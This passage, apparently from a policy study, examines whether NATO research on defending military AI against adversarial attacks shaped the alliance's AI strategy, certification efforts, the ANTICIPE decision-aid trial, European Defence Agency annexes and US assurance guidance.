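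The attack experiments at the IST-190 symposium probably did not influence the strategy. Researchers presented them in the same month that ministers approved it, when officials would already have finished most of the negotiation.

### The revision of 2024

The first strategy had six intended outcomes, and the revised one has nine. One of the nine is an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which would use test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for companies developing defence technology. Another is a growing range of standards, assessment templates and review processes. NATO also wants members to make measurable commitments through its defence planning process. These concern bringing AI into their forces, and the public text does not extend them to making that AI resistant to attack.

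The two exploratory teams that MITRE staff led from March 2023 were supposed to inform this revision. The timing fits, since a one-year team would have finished a few months before NATO published the new text. The public version does not mention MITRE, the STO or either team, so the only way to check whether they influenced it is to compare its content with the teams' aims.

| Aim of the exploratory teams | Closest match in the public text of 2024 |
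|---|---|
| Measure how ready an organisation is for AI, including its rules, data, staff and budget | A workforce ready for AI, good data and assessment templates, but no maturity model |
| Share protected information about threats and vulnerabilities | Exchange of information and good practice, with no specific mention of vulnerabilities |
| Improve defences against attacks on AI | A heading about minimising adversarial interference |
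| Develop exercises in which a red team attacks AI systems | Testing under varied technological, procedural and operational conditions, with no mention of a simulated attacker |

The revised strategy matches the work of IST-ET-124, the team on AI adoption, fairly well. It repeatedly refers to readiness, which a maturity model measures. However, many governments and consultancies were using the same vocabulary by 2024. The plan for test centres isn't good evidence of MITRE's influence either, because the 2021 strategy already contained a version of it.

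The public text poorly matches the work of IST-ET-125, the team on threats. The three paragraphs under the heading about adversarial interference cover international norms for safe use, disinformation and other hostile uses of AI, and strategic foresight, but none describes an attack on an allied model. The 2021 text, which NATO issued before the team existed, was more specific about such attacks. If the team had strongly influenced the public text, the passage on attacks would probably have become more detailed.

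But both public texts are summaries, which could easily omit details about attacks. Some evidence suggests that the full versions contain more. In its highlights for 2023, NATO STO reports that the AI strategy cites ANTICIPE, a decision aid that STO groups worked on, as an example of AI-assisted decision-making, but neither public text mentions ANTICIPE. The summary could likewise omit a passage based on IST-ET-125's findings. The team therefore plausibly influenced the revision, more so on adoption than on attacks, but nobody outside NATO can show this from the published wording.

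### A certification standard due in 2023

NATO set up its Data and AI Review Board in 2022 to help govern the responsible development and use of AI, and describes it as a forum for allies and the focal point for that work. A certification standard from such a board could require companies to apply research on robustness.

The board began work on an artificial intelligence certification standard at a meeting on 7 February 2023. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023), the standard was meant to be user-friendly, include quality controls and help companies and institutions show that their projects complied with international law and NATO's values. The board planned to finish it by the end of that year.

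No finished standard seems to be public. NATO's slides from a March 2024 presentation list the board's creation among the milestones of its technology policy, but no standard. This is weak evidence, because most of the other milestones are strategies and plans, and a technical standard might not have qualified. The revised AI strategy is better evidence, because in it NATO says it still has to develop a baseline recommendation on testing and certification, and first needs to better understand which testers, laboratories and certification bodies exist.

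It is also unclear whether the board has used or cited any STO work. The 2023 announcement emphasises law and values, but a sticker can still fool a detector that satisfies both. The board might cover such attacks under the principle of reliability, since the standard was meant to put the principles of responsible use into practice.

It may be difficult to write a standard that is both user-friendly and demanding about attack tests. In the simplest version, developers would state whether they had tested the system against adversarial inputs, and a developer who had used one weak attack could truthfully say yes. A better version would also require the details that the IST-169 survey shows to matter, but providing them takes a specialist, and many small suppliers don't employ one.

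### ANTICIPE, a tool that reached an exercise

ANTICIPE, software for headquarters staff, shows how far STO work on AI can progress, although it does not concern defending models against attack. Before an operation, a commander lists "critical information requirements", the facts that would call for a decision. *AI in support of complex decision-making* (Desclaux, 2019), a set of slides on the project, links these requirements to numbered triggers and cues. For instance, a commander might need to know if an enemy brigade is about to cross a river. Movement of bridging equipment and a sudden drop in radio traffic would be cues that together might trigger an alert. The software automatically searches reports from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace for such information. It also includes a wargaming tool to help staff work out what to do.

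The project began under task group IST-157, which studied the human side of using AI in command and control, with partners from universities and industry. NATO's centre of excellence for command and control (C2COE) had contributed two experts to the group since 2017. The goal for 2020, according to NATO C2COE's *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020), was to test ANTICIPE in one of NATO's large Steadfast Jupiter exercises. The pandemic prevented the test, and the war in Ukraine delayed it further.

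A successor group, IST-192, tried the software at Steadfast Jupiter 2023, an exercise with 7,000 players that rehearsed a response under Article 5, NATO's collective defence clause. The exercise was classified NATO Secret, so the team first had to take the software through security accreditation. A "shadow" headquarters then used the software for two weeks under the team's supervision. This arrangement kept any software errors from misdirecting the main exercise.

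NATO STO reports that the trial moved ANTICIPE from technology readiness level 4 to level 6. On this nine-point scale, level 4 usually means that a technology works in a laboratory, level 6 that a prototype works in a realistic setting, and level 9 that the finished system has been proven in operations. The STO acknowledges that the live performance "was not perfect" but gives no figures in its public account. It calls the project a clear success, partly because visiting generals and admirals showed interest. An experimental team can reasonably be pleased with that interest, but it is not evidence of a policy change or a purchase.

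NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Human Considerations in Artificial Intelligence for Command and Control* (2023) lists the command's innovation branch as the experiment's sponsor and says the experiment would inform its continuing work on new concepts and capabilities. According to the STO, NATO decision-makers also expected to test ANTICIPE in later exercises.

It is unclear whether the findings have been used. In its 2024 highlights, NATO STO describes the 2023 trial again, calls ANTICIPE the first AI-based decision aid tested in an Article 5 exercise, and announces a forthcoming technical report. No later trial or purchase of ANTICIPE seems to be public. There is no sign that NATO compared it with the Maven Smart System, which NATO bought in 2025 for similar work. But a headquarters that already has a working commercial system has less reason to pay for developing a prototype through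 its last three technology readiness levels.

ANTICIPE had several advantages that a survey of robustness measures lacks. Users could install and try it, a NATO command sponsored it, a centre of excellence helped plan the test, and the exercise provided a deadline. Even so, six years passed between the centre's first involvement and the trial.

The trial was also an opportunity to use the STO's work on attacks. Its published aims cover trust, situational awareness, the operators' mental workload and the effect on a headquarters' routine, but not deception. Software that looks for cues in incoming reports is an obvious target for an enemy who can plant a report. A red team could have added, say, 20 false reports about bridging equipment and counted how many raised an alert, and how many of those alerts the staff believed. The accreditation shows that the software met the requirements for a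 secret network, but software that meets them could still accept a plausible false report from a genuine source.

### The European Defence Agency's annexes

Citations are easier to check than influence on a strategy. The European Defence Agency's May 2025 risk annex is a good place to look for them, since most of the agency's member states also belong to NATO and the document deals directly with attacks. It describes evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks, a category that includes model extraction and inversion. For each risk, it lists the possible damage, the qualities to measure and some remedies.

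The annex cites no STO work, but it has only two bibliography entries and a few footnotes, so the working group left out nearly everything it must have read. The annex's technical content is better evidence of whether the group used STO findings than the missing citation is.

For evasion attacks, the working group recommends measuring explainability and reliability. It lists robustness for oracle attacks but not for evasion. The IST-169 survey offers several measures designed for evasion, beginning with accuracy under attack. The annex also includes gradient masking among the defences, although Athalye and colleagues had broken several such defences in 2018 and the survey warned about attacks that fail for reasons like gradient masking. The annex warns that no single defence is enough and that defences can reduce performance, but it doesn't warn specifically about gradient masking.

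A working group that had relied on the NATO survey would probably have handled both points differently. That is stronger evidence against use than the short bibliography, though it concerns only one survey and one annex. Some members may have known the survey but failed to persuade the others, or may have written other parts of the text.

A companion annex from the European Defence Agency sets out a ten-level process that runs from a first idea to monitoring a system in service. A project must pass a review at the end of each level before it moves up. The annex also covers toolkits for testing resistance to adversarial attacks, but it is unclear whether that part draws on STO research. The process would suit the STO's methods well, because reviewers could require a stronger attack at each level, from random noise in an early experiment to a white-box attack on the prototype and printed patterns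 in a field trial.

### An American framework and a handbook for commanders

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for the US Department of Defense to decide whether an AI system is fit for service. Developers start with a claim that the system will do its job, within a defined scope, without unacceptable risk. They divide this claim into smaller ones, collect evidence for each, and submit the argument to reviewers. After the system enters service, they monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals or when something important changes.

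The framework treats attacks as one source of risk among several. Kapusta and colleagues describe how separate reviews can miss the risk of an attack. In their example, penetration testers look for familiar software flaws in a robot, while a safety board checks that its mechanical parts are reliable. Both approve the robot without noticing that an adversarial patch could make it move dangerously. At the NATO symposium in 2021, researchers from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had made a similar case for testing whole systems.

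The institutions overlap as well. One of the framework's seven authors works at the Johns Hopkins laboratory, one at MITRE and five in the Pentagon's office for data and AI. Yet none of the framework's 22 references is to NATO or the STO. They include MITRE ATLAS, the attack catalogue that IST-ET-125 built on. Because ATLAS is older than the exploratory team, this citation shows MITRE's influence on the Pentagon but is not evidence of NATO's.

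The overlap in people could mean that members brought the NATO groups' ideas into American guidance without citing them, but the ideas may well have moved the other way, since American laboratories developed their views on testing at home and then presented them to NATO. The United States also has more specialists than any other ally, so it has the least need for a multinational group to summarise the subject. Guidance from a smaller ally would be a fairer test of whether the findings have been used, because a smaller ally would gain more from a group's work.

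The framework would not require anyone to run a particular attack, even if the Pentagon adopted it in full. Kapusta and colleagues call for extra documents on adversarial machine learning where a system needs them, but leave the methods and the acceptable level of risk to the developers and their organisations. Those documents could include the STO's measures, but somebody in each programme would have to choose them.

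In March 2026 the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military centre in Germany that advises NATO, published a guide to AI for officers. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) is for commanders who have to judge a product without being engineers. The centre distributes it to all NATO commands and defence ministries, but the handbook does not represent NATO policy.

About one of the handbook's roughly 50 pages covers deliberate misuse by adversaries. The foreword lists biased data, opaque algorithms and excessive trust in automation as risks, but does not mention attacks on models. It is unclear whether the handbook cites any STO research. Attacks on models would fit the handbook's purpose, because the foreword encourages officers to ask suppliers the right questions. Even without understanding gradients, a commander could ask who attacked the product, what they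 knew about it and how often they succeeded.

### Contracts and national test standards

It is unclear whether any contract, national requirement or test standard refers to an STO group on adversarial machine learning. Such a reference would be hard to find because ministries often keep detailed test requirements in unpublished annexes. Contracts are also more likely to refer to a standard than to the researchers behind it. It is more useful to look for a clause that specifies an attack, a limit on the attacker or white-box access for government testers. Such a clause would show that the buyer took the problem seriously, but rarely where the buyer learned about it.

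The STO has reported that its findings on other subjects have been used. It says that "various international acquisition programs", which it doesn't name, have adopted the results of MSG-195, a group that worked on supplying military simulations through cloud computing. In its highlights for 2023, it also says that several nations had begun to use simulation when deciding in which winds a helicopter can safely land on a ship, the subject of the group AVT-315. The STO's maritime centre had also helped to get its method of assigning tasks to unmanned vehicles into a NATO standardisation agreement.

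These claims are brief and come from an organisation describing its own achievements, but they suggest that the STO publicises uptake when it can. Neither year's highlights list an activity devoted to adversarial machine learning in the table of contents, partly because IST-215 and IST-221 were due to start only in 2024 and had no final results to publicise.

### Two readings of a thin record

The evidence could mean that allies have used very little of the research. The European annex and the American framework don't cite the STO, and the annex recommends a type of defence that the NATO survey gave reasons to distrust. The public text of the AI strategy became less specific about attacks after an exploratory team studied them. The STO advertises its influence on simulation and helicopters but makes no comparable public claim about adversarial machine learning.

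This reading doesn't require anybody to have ignored good advice. The groups had published a survey of measures, some symposium papers and a design for an agent that nobody had built, little of which a buyer could use directly. Demand may also have been low. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian research centre ICDS, describes the adoption of military AI across NATO's European members as uneven. A ministry with no AI detector in service has little reason to write a test for attacks on one. Demand will grow as more countries buy such systems, so the reports from IST-215 and IST-221 may be better timed than IST-169's survey.

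Allies may instead have used the findings informally, through experts who brief colleagues at home, or in classified tests. The full AI strategy apparently contains at least one STO example that the summary omits, so outsiders cannot see all of the uptake.

This reading is weak because a lack of public evidence can never count against it. It would be more convincing if a former group member described writing a requirement, or if suppliers complained about having to pass attack tests.

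By a rough calculation, the missing citations are only weak evidence against wide use. Suppose that wide use and almost no use are equally likely at the outset, and that each relevant document would have a 20% chance of citing the STO if the findings were widely used and no chance if they were hardly used. Two documents without a citation, such as the European annex and the American framework, would lower the probability of wide use from 50% to about 39%. Ten would lower it to about 10%. The 20% is a guess, and it should be lower for a document with a two-item bibliography, so a missing citation there would be even weaker evidence.
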